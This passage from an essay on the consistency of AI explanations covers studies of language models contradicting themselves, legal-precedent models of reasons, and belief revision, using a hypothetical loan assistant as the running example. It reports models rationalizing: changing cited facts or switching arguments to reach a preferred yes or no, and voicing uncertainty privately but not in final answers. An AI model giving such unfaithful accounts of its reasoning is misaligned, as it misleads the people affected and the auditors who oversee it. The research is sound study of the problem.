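| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking up to 64,000 tokens | 0.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking up to 1,024 tokens | 0.04% |

Tokens are words or fragments of words, and "thinking" is extra reasoning before the reply. The lowest rate is two pairs out of 4,834. Part of the reason is that this version of Claude often declined to answer, and a model that makes no claim cannot contradict itself. It declined at least once in ten tries on 27.1 percent of the questions, compared with 6.5 percent for the version with more room to think, which sometimes invented grounds for a yes or a no. But when Arcuschin and colleagues let five models answer "N/A", the rate for GPT-4o-mini fell only to 12.81 percent, and the rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking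 rose slightly.

Random variation doesn't seem to explain the results. GPT-4o-mini's rate stayed between 12.7 and 13.7 percent when the researchers varied how random its word choice was. For eight models with low rates, they collected 100 answers to each question in the flagged pairs. On average, 76 percent of those pairs still met the criteria, so about a quarter of the original cases were not stable.

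### Changed facts and switched arguments

In one of the clearest examples, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It answered no 198 times out of 200, reasoning correctly that the river is in the Northern Hemisphere and the salt flat in the Southern. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it answered no 126 times out of 200, although the correct answer is yes. In many of those responses, it argued that places on different continents are too far apart for "south of" to mean anything.

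Answering no to both the original question and the reversed one contradicts the model's own statement that the places are in different hemispheres. Without that statement, the two answers would be consistent, since neither place would be south of the other if they shared a latitude. The model had the geography right but changed its standard for comparing places. A difference in context can justify such a change, but nothing in the reversed question called for a new standard.

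In other cases the model changed the facts it cited. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered yes both when asked whether *The Great Hunt* was longer than *House of Leaves* and when asked the reverse. It always put *House of Leaves* at about 700 pages, but it gave *The Great Hunt* over 800 pages in seven of ten answers to the first question and about 600 in all ten answers to the second. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking, dated a Tamil film's release before or after 1999 to fit the question. It expressed uncertainty about the date in 32 percent of its private reasoning and in none of its final answers.

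Changed facts are easier for an auditor to find than contradictory reasons. If one letter lists Dana's repayments as $1,800 and another lists them as $1,200, the auditor only has to compare the figures. Suppose instead that someone at the bank asks the assistant whether Dana is a greater risk than Omar. It answers no, because Omar's repayments take a larger share of his income. When asked whether Omar is a greater risk than Dana, it also answers no, because people in different occupations can't be compared. Every figure in the two answers may be correct, so to find the conflict, the auditor has to state the principle behind each answer and apply it to the other.

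Arcuschin and colleagues used a language model to sort the unfaithful pairs, and caution that the categories overlap. Among the eight models with at least 30 such pairs, the median share with changed facts but no switched arguments was 52 percent, and the median share with switched arguments but no changed facts was 18 percent. Some answers fell into neither group. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for instance, sometimes reasoned correctly about two places in Syria and then gave the answer opposite to its reasoning, which an auditor who compared only the stated reasons would miss. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) found similar causes in a different test, including changed dates, a preference for answering "before" over "after", and mistakes when a model reversed the order of two things while reasoning.

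### Rationalization or recall?

The facts may have changed for a more innocent reason, which is that the wording of a question affects what the model recalls. Perhaps Gemini retrieved a figure of 800 pages for one question and 600 for the other. Each explanation would then be faithful to what the model had retrieved, as in the example of the dog.

Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that they have not ruled this out, but they offer several pieces of evidence against it. One is that the errors are systematic. Models lean towards yes or no on whole groups of questions, and often state the facts correctly in one version of a question but change them in the other. This is suggestive, but errors in recall could also be systematic. If the words "released later" make a model more likely to recall a later date for whichever film is named first, it will lean towards yes without having chosen an answer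 in advance.

Arcuschin and colleagues also trained a linear probe, a simple statistical predictor, on the internal activity of one model, Llama 3.3 70B, as it read the prompt. The probe predicted how often the model would say yes to questions of a given type. On types left out of the training, the best probe accounted for about two thirds of the variation. The model's activity therefore carries information about its lean toward yes or no before any written reasoning begins, but this doesn't show that the lean causes the answers. They suggest testing that by altering the activity and seeing whether the answers change.

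The switched arguments are harder to explain away. When a model cites the same facts in both answers but reasons from them differently, the switch cannot be due to what it recalled.

Two other experiments suggest that models often have an answer before they reason. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) made models answer at successive points in their reasoning, and in about half of the multiple-choice examples the answer never changed. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) removed the written reasoning, and in 18 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, at most 20 percent of the answers changed. Substituting incorrect reasoning changed answers more often, and on one task it changed more than half of every model's answers. An early answer is therefore not always final, and it may stay the same simply because the question was easy.

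On balance, rationalization is the better explanation when only the argument changes, but faulty recall is still a serious possibility when only the facts change. Dana's assistant has her file in its prompt, so faulty recall should be less of a problem than in a quiz about obscure films. If her figures still changed from one letter to the next, rationalization would be a more likely cause.

### Tests of newer models

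Arcuschin and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025. Gu and Chen (2026) included newer models in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, but examined only answers, not explanations. They wrote 350 logic questions with four rewordings each. One question states that the ground is wet if it is raining and that it is raining, then asks whether the ground is wet. One rewording asks whether it is not the case that the ground is not wet.

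GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9 percent of the original questions correctly, but got all five versions right for only 60.3 percent of them. GPT-5.4 got all five right for 86.6 percent, and o4-mini, an older model built for reasoning, for 96.9 percent. Putting a question in the passive voice made little difference. GPT-5.4-mini did worst when the rewording replaced a rule with its contrapositive, changing "if it is raining, the ground is wet" to "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining".

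More reasoning raised GPT-5.4-mini's score to 85.4 percent but left GPT-5.4's unchanged. GPT-5.4 improved on several kinds of question, but on those about "all" and "some" it began wrongly answering "cannot be determined", 119 times out of 250. The score counts every wrong answer as an inconsistency, so it understates the consistency of a model that gives the same wrong answer to all equivalent versions of a question. Still, GPT-5.4-mini's low score without extra reasoning mostly reflects real conflicts between its answers, because it got nearly all the original questions right.

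### From yes or no to a rate

Chatbots normally choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different letters. Suppose that in a proportion p of its letters the assistant writes that Dana's debt is high, and in the rest it writes that the debt is not high. The chance that two independent letters contradict each other is 2p(1 − p). If p is 0.9, this is 18 percent.

Among n letters, the chance of finding at least one contradiction is

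1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

because the letters agree only if they all make the same claim. With p at 0.99, the chance is about 2 percent for two letters and 63 percent for a hundred. Almost any assistant will contradict itself eventually if the auditor collects enough letters. It is more useful to ask how often it does so, and the answer means little without the number of letters compared. The same applies to the measure in *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), which is the share of sets of paraphrased questions that receive at least two different answers. Adding paraphrases to a set can only raise it.

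Arcuschin and colleagues report the percentage of question pairs that meet their criteria, which can differ widely from the percentage of answer pairs that conflict. A model that answered every question by tossing a coin would contradict itself on half of all pairs, by saying yes twice or no twice, but very few of those pairs would meet the criteria. Conversely, on one flagged pair, the Ajay River questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash would say no to both only about 62 percent of the time (0.99 × 0.63) if it answered each question once. A rate of 0.04 percent therefore doesn't mean that only four pairs of answers in ten thousand conflict.

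Random choice can produce contradictory letters even when the assistant's credences obey the laws of probability. Suppose the assistant has a credence of 0.7 that Dana's debt is high and 0.3 that it is not, and makes each claim as often as its credence in it. Two of its letters will then conflict 42 percent of the time. The assistant could avoid this by always making the more probable claim, or by telling Dana how sure it is.

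Removing the randomness does not remove every contradiction. Gu and Chen set all their models except o4-mini to pick the likeliest words, and the models still failed on reworded questions. Taking a majority vote over several runs is not a complete remedy either, as three runs of the loan assistant show:

| | Is her debt high? | Is her history short? | Are both true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
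| Run 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Run 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority answers are inconsistent even though each run is consistent. Salla and colleagues note that, in general, voting on each question separately does not ensure consistency across questions. Their alternative uses a logic program to check each new answer against the earlier ones and repairs any conflict. On open-weight models that are now fairly old, it raised the share of consistent sets of answers from 56 to 94 percent without making the models answer "unknown" more often.

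The remaining conflicts may be more than noise around one stable opinion. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests this on choices between pairs of options. If a model has a single ranking with independent random noise, and usually prefers A to B and B to C, it should prefer A to C at least as often as it shows the stronger of those two preferences. All the models tested broke this rule too often for any single ranking with noise to explain. In a set of moral dilemmas, for example, gpt-oss-20b chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. If Dana's assistant ranks her weaknesses in a circle like this, collecting more letters may only show the same circle again.

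### The preface paradox

The preface paradox suggests that it is too strong to require consistency among all the claims the assistant has written and not withdrawn. In the paradox, an author stands by every claim in a book but admits that the book contains mistakes. Makinson (1965) argued in *The Paradox of the Preface* that the admission is as rational as the claims, because readers have found mistakes in the author's earlier books.

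Suppose the assistant has written 200 letters, each containing one factual claim that is 98 percent likely to be true, and that the errors are independent. The probability that all 200 are true is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 1.8 percent. The assistant then drafts a note to the regulator admitting that at least one of the letters contains an error. The note is about 98.2 percent likely to be true, slightly more than any single claim in the letters. But adding it makes a consistent set of claims inconsistent, because the note is true only if at least one of the 200 claims is false.

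This result depends on the errors being independent. If they all came from the same faulty data feed, the claims might be either all true or all false, and the chance that they were all true could be as high as 98 percent. The note would then be unjustified. Real errors are probably partly correlated.

Makinson tentatively answered that each of the author's beliefs is rational but the whole set is not, and that the author would have to change some of them to make the set rational. Makinson called this implication "perhaps unwelcome" and didn't identify which beliefs to change. Nearly half a century later, *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes* (Makinson, 2012) accepts that inconsistent beliefs can be rational and proposes criteria for when someone may reasonably keep them.

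#### Giving up joint consistency

Several philosophers have drawn that conclusion. Clarke's *Preface Writers Are Consistent* reports an argument by one of them, Richard Foley, that avoiding inconsistency can mean giving up more true beliefs than false ones, as in the earlier example of the ten lottery tickets.

For the assistant, this would mean that the note and the 200 letters can all stand, but it would not excuse Dana's contradictory letters. If k claims cannot all be true, at least one must be false, so their probabilities of being false must add up to at least 1. Claims that are 98 percent likely contribute 0.02 each, and it takes 50 of them to reach 1. A conflict among fewer than 50 claims therefore proves that at least one of them is less than 98 percent likely. Conflicts among fewer claims are more serious because at least one claim must be even less likely. In a conflict between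 two claims, at least one has a probability of 50 percent or less.

Clarke's main objection to giving up consistency concerns deductive argument. Normally, a person who accepts the premises of a valid argument must accept the conclusion or give up a premise. If inconsistent beliefs can be rational, the person might be free to keep the premises and deny the conclusion. A possible reply uses the same arithmetic. Five premises that are each 98 percent likely guarantee that a conclusion drawn from all of them is at least 90 percent likely, while 200 such premises guarantee no minimum likelihood. A short argument, such as a loan letter, therefore keeps most of its force. Makinson's later paper similarly suggests treating the step from separate claims to their conjunction as a "lossy" rule.

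#### Requiring only coherent credences

The paradox disappears if the requirement applies to degrees of belief. A credence of 0.98 in each claim and 0.018 in all of them together is consistent with the laws of probability. The assistant would then attach probabilities to its reasons, and an auditor would check those probabilities against one another.

This works well for the bank's internal estimates but less well for Dana. She needs to know what the bank took to be true about her so that she can dispute it, and the bank either refused the loan because of her debt or it did not. The requirement also doesn't specify how high a credence must be to justify a flat statement. Without such a rule, an assistant with coherent credences could still send her both letters.

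#### Keeping the demand within one argument

The remaining option is to require joint consistency only of claims used together to support the same conclusion. The reasons in one letter together support the refusal, so if they cannot all be true, they fail to support it. No argument relies on all 200 letters at once, and the bank can decide each application without assuming that it got the other 199 right.

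Clarke reaches a similar result with a different argument. In Clarke's example, a historian, Jennifer, gives lectures based on her book. A questioner accuses her of arrogance because claiming each thing she said amounts to claiming that she made no mistakes. The accusation seems absurd. Jennifer can reply that she stands by each claim and never addressed whether all of them were right. Clarke concludes that her beliefs are consistent because the book and the preface belong to different contexts and rule out different possibilities.

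However, a limit of one argument would be too lenient if applied strictly. Dana's two letters are separate arguments, and she still can't use both. The limit should include every explanation of the same decision, since the person affected will read them together. When explanations concern different decisions, an auditor can use the size of the conflict as a guide to whether it needs correcting. Two letters to different customers that give opposite accounts of the same lending rule need correcting at once, even though no single decision depends on both. The note to the regulator can stay as it is, and the bank should act on it by rechecking the letters, about four of which are probably wrong.

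## What a reason given in one case requires in the next

Letters to different customers can conflict even when every fact in them is correct. Suppose Priya applies for the same kind of loan as Dana. Priya has a steady income, no missed payments and a short credit history, and the assistant approves her loan "because your income is steady". Dana's file has the same three features plus high debt, and the assistant refuses her loan "because your credit history is short". Both reasons are true of both applicants, yet the assistant uses one to justify an approval and the other to justify a refusal.

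Whether the letters conflict depends on what "because" means. On a strict reading, a reason guarantees the decision, so Priya's letter implies that everyone with a steady income gets the loan. On a defeasible reading, a reason only outweighs whatever counted against the decision in that case. Priya's steady income made up for her short history, but it might not make up for something worse. Computer scientists have developed the strict reading for automated decisions, and researchers on legal precedent have developed the defeasible one for courts.

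### Reasons that guarantee a decision

Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, define strict reasons for a classifier, a system that puts every possible case into one of a fixed set of classes, such as "approve" and "refuse". An abductive explanation of a decision is a set of features that meets three conditions:

- The case has all of these features.
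- Every possible case that has them gets the same decision.
- Dropping any one of them would break the second condition.

A set that meets the first two conditions is a sufficient reason. The third keeps the reason short.

Cooper and Amgoud also state a requirement on all of a classifier's explanations together, which they call coherence. The word usually implies mutual support, but they mean only that reasons do not clash. If E is a reason for one decision and E′ is a reason for a different one, no possible case may have all the features in both E and E′. Their example is a classifier that separates mammals from other animals. Suppose the explanation for a mouse is that it feeds its young milk, and the explanation for an eagle is that it lays eggs. Each explanation is plausible alone, but together they violate coherence because a platypus does both.

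Loan letters can fail in the same way. Suppose the assistant approves Priya because her income is steady and refuses Luis because his debt is high. Priya's debt is not high and Luis's income is not steady, so neither applicant is a counterexample to the reason given to the other. But Dana, who has a steady income and high debt, satisfies both reasons, and the assistant can't both approve and refuse her.

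Sufficient reasons always pass this test. If one applicant satisfied a sufficient reason for approval and another for refusal, the classifier would have to both approve and refuse her, which is impossible. A failure therefore proves that at least one of the two reasons does not guarantee its decision. Priya's letter would no longer conflict with Luis's if it read "because your income is steady and your debt is not high", since nobody's debt can be both high and not high.

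Two reasons for opposite decisions conflict only if some possible case fits both. An approval "because you have paid a mortgage for 20 years" and a refusal "because you are 19" do not conflict, because nobody fits both descriptions. Cooper and Amgoud therefore let the auditor list constraints that rule out impossible cases.

These constraints expose a weakness in the strict reading. Suppose the assistant refuses everyone with less than two years of credit history and considers nothing else. If nobody can borrow before turning 18, every 18-year-old applicant has less than two years of history. "Because you are 18" is then a sufficient reason for refusal, although the assistant never considers age. Cooper and Amgoud call such reasons superfluous, and remove them by preferring reasons that cover more possible cases. "Because your history is short" covers every 18-year-old and many other people,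 so it is the preferred reason. This works here, but the rule only compares which cases the reasons cover, so it doesn't show that the preferred reason produced the decision.

### Checking every possible applicant

To confirm that a reason is sufficient, an auditor must show that no possible applicant is a counterexample. If each file has 30 yes-or-no features and the reason mentions two of them, the other 28 can be combined in 2²⁸ ways, or about 268 million. Even when the auditor knows the classifier's exact rule, the problem is co-NP-complete. One counterexample quickly shows that the reason is insufficient, but no known method can always confirm within a reasonable time that none exists. Cooper and Amgoud add that for a black box, or a neural network too large to write out as a formula, the only method is to try every case.

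The obvious shortcut is to look only at a sample of files. With m files and n features, the check takes a number of steps proportional to m × n, so 10,000 files with 30 features need about 300,000 comparisons. The price is that the coherence property no longer holds. Cooper and Amgoud give an example with four features, which translates easily into a lending rule. Suppose a bank approves anyone who has a steady income and low debt, and anyone who has a guarantor and savings. An auditor who doesn't know the rule sees six files:

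| Applicant | Steady income | Low debt | Guarantor | Savings | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Yes | No | No | Refuse |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | Yes | Refuse |
| 3 | No | Yes | Yes | No | Refuse |
| 4 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Approve |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Approve |
| 6 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Approve |

Both applicants with a steady income got the loan, and nobody in the sample has both a steady income and high debt, so a steady income wrongly looks sufficient for approval. Both applicants without savings were refused, so a lack of savings looks sufficient for refusal. A seventh applicant with a steady income and no savings would satisfy both reasons. The bank's actual rule would approve her if her debt were low and refuse her if it were high.

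A larger sample helps, since each new file can only eliminate reasons that had seemed sufficient. But Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui (2024) prove in *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers* that no method that works from a sample can guarantee all three of these properties: every decision gets a reason taken from its own file, no reason includes a feature that the sample shows to be unnecessary, and reasons for opposite decisions never fit the same possible case.

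Some earlier methods avoided clashes by leaving some decisions unexplained. Amgoud and colleagues instead allow longer reasons, and describe a broad family of methods that explain every decision without clashes. The crudest method cites the applicant's whole file. Such letters never clash, because two different files cannot both describe one applicant completely, but Dana's letter would only repeat what she had told the bank.

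All these results also assume that the system always makes the same decision about the same file. A language model that chooses its words partly at random doesn't, so an auditor would need to run each file several times to find the model's usual decision. Applications written in ordinary prose also have no fixed list of features. So for a loan assistant, the strict test is better at refuting a claimed guarantee than at confirming one.

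### Reasons that outweigh other reasons

Judges rarely offer guarantees. A judge who rules for a tenant because the landlord gave no notice is not promising that every tenant without notice will win, since the next one may have set fire to the kitchen. But the ruling has to count for something, or lower courts would have nothing to follow. The philosopher John Horty, building on work by the legal theorist Grant Lamond, developed the "reason model" of precedent to say exactly what it counts for. Canavotto, in *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases*, sets out the model in steps, given here with Dana's bank in place of a court:

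1. A factor is a relevant fact that favours one side. A steady income and a record without missed payments favour approval, and a short history and high debt favour refusal.
2. A reason is a set of factors that all favour the same side. It holds for an applicant whose file contains all of them. A reason with more factors is at least as strong as any reason it contains.
3. A rule links a reason to a decision, as in "steady income → approve". The rule is defeasible, so stronger reasons on the other side can override it.
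4. A case consists of a file X, a decision, and a rule for that decision whose reason R holds in the file.
5. Each case induces a priority ordering. The decision shows that R, and any reason that contains R, outweighs every opposing reason in the file. In symbols, U < V if U is an opposing reason contained in X, and V is a reason for the decision that contains R.
6. A case base is a set of cases. It is inconsistent if it ranks some pair of reasons both ways, so that U < V and V < U.

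A case is much like a record in which the question and the context stay fixed. They have to stay fixed because some reasons support an answer in one context and count against it in another.

### Priya's letter and Dana's

The only factor against Priya in her file is her short history, and her letter cites her steady income. The letter therefore implies that a steady income outweighs a short history. It also implies that a steady income and a clean payment record together outweigh a short history, since the combination is at least as strong as a steady income alone. It implies no ranking for high debt, which isn't in her file.

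Now take Dana's refusal, with the three reasons that her file could support:

| Reason in Dana's letter | Priority that it induces | Does it conflict with Priya's letter? |
|---|---|---|
| Short history | Short history outweighs steady income | Yes |
| Short history and high debt together | The two together outweigh steady income | No |
| High debt | High debt outweighs steady income | No |

Each reason also outweighs her clean payment record, alone or combined with her income. The letter that cites only her short history reverses Priya's ranking. The letter that cites both her history and her debt does not reverse it, because Priya's file did not contain that combination. The assistant's first letter to Dana, which cited her high debt, is also consistent with Priya's.

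The decisions are the same in every row, so the fault in the first row is in the reason. The bank can keep both decisions and correct Dana's letter, as long as the corrected letter is faithful. If the assistant refused her only because of her short history, adding her debt to the letter would remove the contradiction but misreport the process. In that case, the bank should reconsider the refusal.

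Canavotto reports Horty's result that a case base is inconsistent exactly when it contains two opposite decisions and the reason for each holds in the other's file. "Your income is steady" is true of Dana and "your history is short" is true of Priya, so their letters conflict. They would not conflict if Dana's letter had said "your history is short and your debt is high", because that is not true of Priya. An auditor can therefore find every conflict by comparing letters two at a time, whereas in the chain of risk bands the conflict could depend on every statement.

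The strict test is harder to pass. A pair of explanations fails it if a possible applicant would satisfy both reasons, even if no such person has ever applied. Priya was approved "because your income is steady," and Dana was refused "because your history is short and your debt is high." These explanations fail the strict test because Dana's income is also steady, but they pass the defeasible test.

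The defeasible test seems the right default for letters like these. They are not promises about every applicant, and a bank that could give only sufficient reasons would have to mention every weakness the applicant did *not* have. But if the bank writes "we never lend to anyone whose repayments exceed half their income", it is giving a guarantee, and the auditor should hold the bank to it.

### What the next applicant can claim

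Priya's letter still commits the assistant to approving any new applicant who has a steady income and has nothing counting against her that did not also count against Priya. To refuse her, the assistant would have to cite factors that it already ranked below a steady income when it approved Priya. Prakken's *A Formal Analysis of some Factor- and Precedent-based Accounts of Precedential Constraint* identifies simple criteria of this kind, based on the relevant differences between the old case and the new one.

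The same test applies to Omar, who had the same four features as Dana but got the loan. If Dana's debt outweighed everything in her favour, Omar's debt should have outweighed everything in his. Approving him contradicts refusing her, whatever reasons the bank gives in its letters. The bank can defend both decisions only by pointing to a relevant difference beyond those four features.

Liu, Lorini and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers*, connect the two readings by proving that a case base is consistent exactly when a single policy fits all of it. The policy covers every combination of factors, though it may leave some undecided. If it approves one applicant, it also approves anyone with at least as much in their favour and no more against them, and the reverse holds for refusals. It must also reach each earlier decision without the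 supporting factors that the stated reason left out.

Under this last condition, Priya's letter implies that the assistant would have approved her without her clean payment record, because the letter does not mention it. An auditor can test this by removing the record from her file and running the assistant again. This is one of many ways to test predictions drawn from an explanation.

Liu and colleagues also show how to turn a defeasible reason into a sufficient one, by adding the absence of every opposing factor missing from the file. Priya's reason becomes "your income is steady and your debt is not high", which is the same repair that the strict reading required. The letter is still readable because only two factors favor refusal, but with fifty it would have to list bankruptcies, fraud alerts and dozens of other things that Priya's file did not contain.

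The strict test can also miss a fault that the defeasible one catches. Suppose an assistant approved everyone with high debt, refused everyone else, and gave the presence or absence of high debt as its reason. It would pass the strict test, because no applicant both has high debt and lacks it. Its letters would fail at once under the reason model, because high debt can't be a reason for approval.

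But the reason model is lenient about longer patterns. Suppose four applicants each have one factor in their favour and one against:

| In favour | Against | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Steady income | Short history | Approve |
| Steady income | High debt | Refuse |
| No missed payments | High debt | Approve |
| No missed payments | Short history | Refuse |

No two of these letters conflict, so the case base is consistent. Yet income outweighs history, history outweighs the payment record, the payment record outweighs debt, and debt outweighs income. No scorecard that gives each factor a fixed number of points could produce all four decisions. This need not be a fault, because factors can interact. High debt may be worrying for someone who has only a salary, and much less so for someone who has proved that they repay. But if the bank tells its customers that it adds up points, the four letters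 show that it does not, and an auditor who relied on the reason model alone would miss this.

Yes-or-no factors also ignore differences of degree. Dana's history is 14 months long. If Priya's is 23 months, both might count as short, but Dana's is clearly the greater weakness, and a refusal that cited its exact length would not obviously contradict Priya's approval. Some versions of the model replace factors with features that come in degrees. Prakken examines several and proposes an alternative that is less expressive but arguably easier to apply. The assistant can make an apparent conflict less likely by saying "your history is only 14 months long" rather than "your history is short".

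### When the letters already conflict

Under the reason model, a court must keep the case base consistent. If the case base is already inconsistent, no new decision can restore consistency, so the rule would forbid every decision. Almost any assistant that writes enough letters will end up with an inconsistent case base.

Canavotto studies a more modest rule that Horty suggested, which is to add no new inconsistency. Write inc(Γ) for the set of pairs of reasons that the case base Γ ranks both ways. A new case c is permitted if

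inc(Γ ∪ {c}) ⊆ inc(Γ)

which means that every conflict present after the decision was already there before it. When the case base is consistent, this is the same as the original rule.

Suppose the bank's files contain Priya's approval "because your income is steady" and the faulty refusal of Dana "because your history is short". Ruth then applies with a steady income, savings and a short history. Her previous lender doesn't report payments, so her file doesn't show whether she missed any. Refusing her would rank a short history above a steady income and savings together. Priya's letter implies the opposite ranking, and Dana's letter doesn't establish either one, because Dana had no savings. The refusal would therefore create a new conflict, so the assistant has to approve the loan. Approving Ruth because her income is steady adds no conflict, since Priya's letter already contains that ranking.

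The rule always leaves the assistant at least one permitted decision. Canavotto proves this by supposing that approving and refusing would each create a new conflict, even if each letter cited every reason in the file that supported its decision. An earlier refusal would then have to conflict with approving, and an earlier approval with refusing. But those two earlier cases would already conflict over the same reasons, so the conflict would not be new.

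Applying the definition directly would be impractical for a large bank, because 20 factors on each side give 2⁴⁰ pairs of opposing reasons, or about 1.1 trillion. Canavotto proves that checking for two kinds of earlier case is enough. A *defeater* is a case that went the other way, where its reason holds in the new file and the new reason holds in its file. A *supporter* is a case that went the same way, for a reason that the new reason contains, and overcame every opposing factor in the new file. A decision breaks the rule only if it has at least one defeater and no supporter. With p earlier cases that went the other way and q that went the same way, the check needs at most p + 2q comparisons, or 3,000 for 1,000 of each.

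Priya's case is a defeater for refusing Ruth, and no case supports refusing her. Dana's case is a defeater for approving Ruth, but Priya's case supports approving her.

After one bad letter to Dana, the rule permits the lender to treat two applicants with identical files in opposite ways. Suppose the next applicant, Elena, has the same file as Priya. Priya's case is a defeater for refusing Elena because of her short history, but Dana's case is a supporter, because there the lender already ranked a short history above a steady income and a clean payment record. The refusal adds no new conflict, so the rule permits it.

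Canavotto suggests a tie-breaker for cases where either decision is permitted but each contradicts some earlier case. One decision is better than another if it has fewer defeaters and at least as many supporters. In Elena's case the decisions tie, because each has one defeater and one supporter. Counting also seems riskier for a language model than for a court, since many of the model's letters may repeat one mistake.

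Courts often lack the power to remove conflicting precedents and have to work with them, but a bank can correct Dana's letter. The rule is therefore most useful as a temporary measure that keeps the damage from spreading while someone finds out which of the conflicting letters is wrong.

Putting the old letters into the assistant's prompt would not replace the check. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) tested this with refund, warranty and claim requests that were close calls under written policies. In all three models tested, decisions shifted towards the recorded outcomes of similar past cases. In the two models tested for both effects, the facts of those cases shifted decisions the other way. A model that follows recorded outcomes may repeat a wrong one, and this result is no evidence that it compares the reasons.

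### Rereading an earlier letter

Suppose the bank's only earlier letters are the approvals of Priya and Ruth, both "because your income is steady". Ben applies with a steady income, a short history and no record of his payments. Both letters require the assistant to approve him. It could avoid this requirement and refuse him by saying that Priya got her loan because of her steady income *and* her clean payment record, and that Ruth got hers because of her steady income *and* her savings. Ben has neither a clean payment record nor savings.

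Courts do this too. Mullins (2026), in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*, calls it restrictive reinterpretation. In one example, a court finds that an airline discriminated against a passenger by refusing to carry a dog, because the dog was an assistance animal. The dog was also on a leash. A later court that doesn't want to force airlines to carry unleashed dogs could decide that the earlier ruling depended on both facts. In a real case, the House of Lords narrowed old precedents that had made employees, and not their employers, liable for injuries to fellow employees, so that the precedents covered only people engaged in the same activity.

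Reinterpretation differs from what lawyers call distinguishing, which means pointing to something new in the present case. When the assistant refuses Dana because of her high debt, it distinguishes her from Priya and adds a ranking to those already in the bank's letters. Reinterpretation removes rankings. After the assistant rereads Priya's letter, a short history still ranks below a steady income combined with a clean record, but no longer below a steady income alone.

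A missing factor should not automatically count as a factor for the other side. If Ben had missed payments, the assistant could reasonably count that against him and openly distinguish him from Priya. But his file doesn't show whether he missed any, and the lack of a record is not evidence that he did. Mullins points out that some absences favour neither side. In a trade secrets dispute, evidence that the defendant bribed an employee helps the plaintiff, but a lack of bribery does not help the defendant. Having a guarantor is probably similar in lending.

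Even the freest form of reinterpretation must leave the decision unchanged, and the new reason must contain the old one and hold in the original file. The assistant can't claim that it approved Priya because of her savings if she had none. Mullins proves that reinterpreting a letter within these limits never makes a consistent case base inconsistent.

If a court may reinterpret every precedent, it can expand each reason to include every factor that favoured the decision. Mullins proves that the reason model then reduces to the weaker "result model", which ignores stated reasons. Under that model, an earlier decision binds the court only if the new case has every factor that favoured the old decision and no opposing factor that the old case lacked.

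For explanations, that would mean the requirement no longer constrained the reasons given. The assistant could reinterpret Dana's faulty letter, "because your history is short", as "because your history is short and your debt is high", and its conflict with Priya's letter would disappear. Every other conflict between reasons could be removed in the same way. Only conflicts between the decisions themselves would remain, such as approving Omar and refusing Dana on the same four factors, and an auditor could find those without reading the explanations.

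Mullins defends the reason model in part by treating reinterpretation as a limited form of overruling, which requires special authority and may belong only in the highest courts. Mullins also explores a restriction under which a court that rereads one case must reread all related cases in the same way. In a simple version, cases are related if they share a reason and at least one opposing factor. Priya's and Ruth's cases are related because both letters cite a steady income and both applicants had a short history. The shared reason can't be reread as "steady income and a clean payment record", which doesn't fit Ruth, or as "steady income and savings", which doesn't fit Priya, so Ben gets his loan. The reason becomes harder to narrow as the assistant gives it to a wider range of applicants.

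Mullins is inclined to see this restriction as a matter of good justification. On that view, a court that ignored it would look unprincipled but would not break a formal rule. A stricter standard seems right for the loan assistant, because a court that narrows a precedent has to do so publicly and defend its reading, whereas a model could narrow a different letter in each of a thousand conversations without anyone noticing.

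An auditor can also test the assistant's reasons by changing a case and rerunning it, a check with no clear counterpart in court. Priya's letter was partly a claim about what produced the decision, so a new reading of it can be false. If the assistant still approves her after the auditor deletes her payment record, that is evidence that the record was not necessary, and the assistant can't now claim it was. If the assistant refuses her, the original letter left out something that mattered. The bank should then openly withdraw the original reason and give Priya the fuller one before using the fuller one to turn Ben away.

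## How explanations should change after new evidence

When the assistant withdraws a reason, it may also have to withdraw other claims. Suppose Nora applies for a personal loan like Dana's and uploads a payslip for $5,000 a month. The credit bureau reports that her repayments are $1,500 a month and that she has never missed one. The assistant approves the loan "because your repayments take only 30 percent of your income". Before the bank sends the money, the employer named on the payslip reports that the payslip is forged.

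By then the assistant stands behind at least seven claims:

1. The bank's document check never passes a forgery.
2. Nora's payslip passed the check.
3. Nora's payslip is genuine.
4. Nora earns $5,000 a month.
5. Her repayments are $1,500 a month.
6. Her repayments take 30 percent of her income.
7. She has missed no payments.

The news contradicts claim 3. It is less obvious what should happen to the other six.

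### The AGM postulates

The standard theory of such changes goes by the name AGM, after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it grew partly out of earlier work by Alchourrón and Makinson on changes in legal codes. The theory applies the three operations described earlier to a belief set K. It writes expansion as K + p, which equals Cn(K ∪ {p}), contraction as K ÷ p and revision as K ∗ p. The Levi identity, which takes its name from Isaac Levi, builds revision out of the other two:

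K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

The assistant first gives up the claim that the payslip is genuine, then adds the claim that it is forged. AGM theory has six basic requirements for revision, called postulates, and each has a counterpart for explanations.

| Postulate | In symbols | Demand on explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K ∗ p = Cn(K ∗ p) | After the news, the system is committed to everything that follows from its revised claims |
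| Success | p ∈ K ∗ p | The system accepts the news |
| Inclusion | K ∗ p ⊆ K + p | It adds nothing beyond the news and what follows from the news and its old claims |
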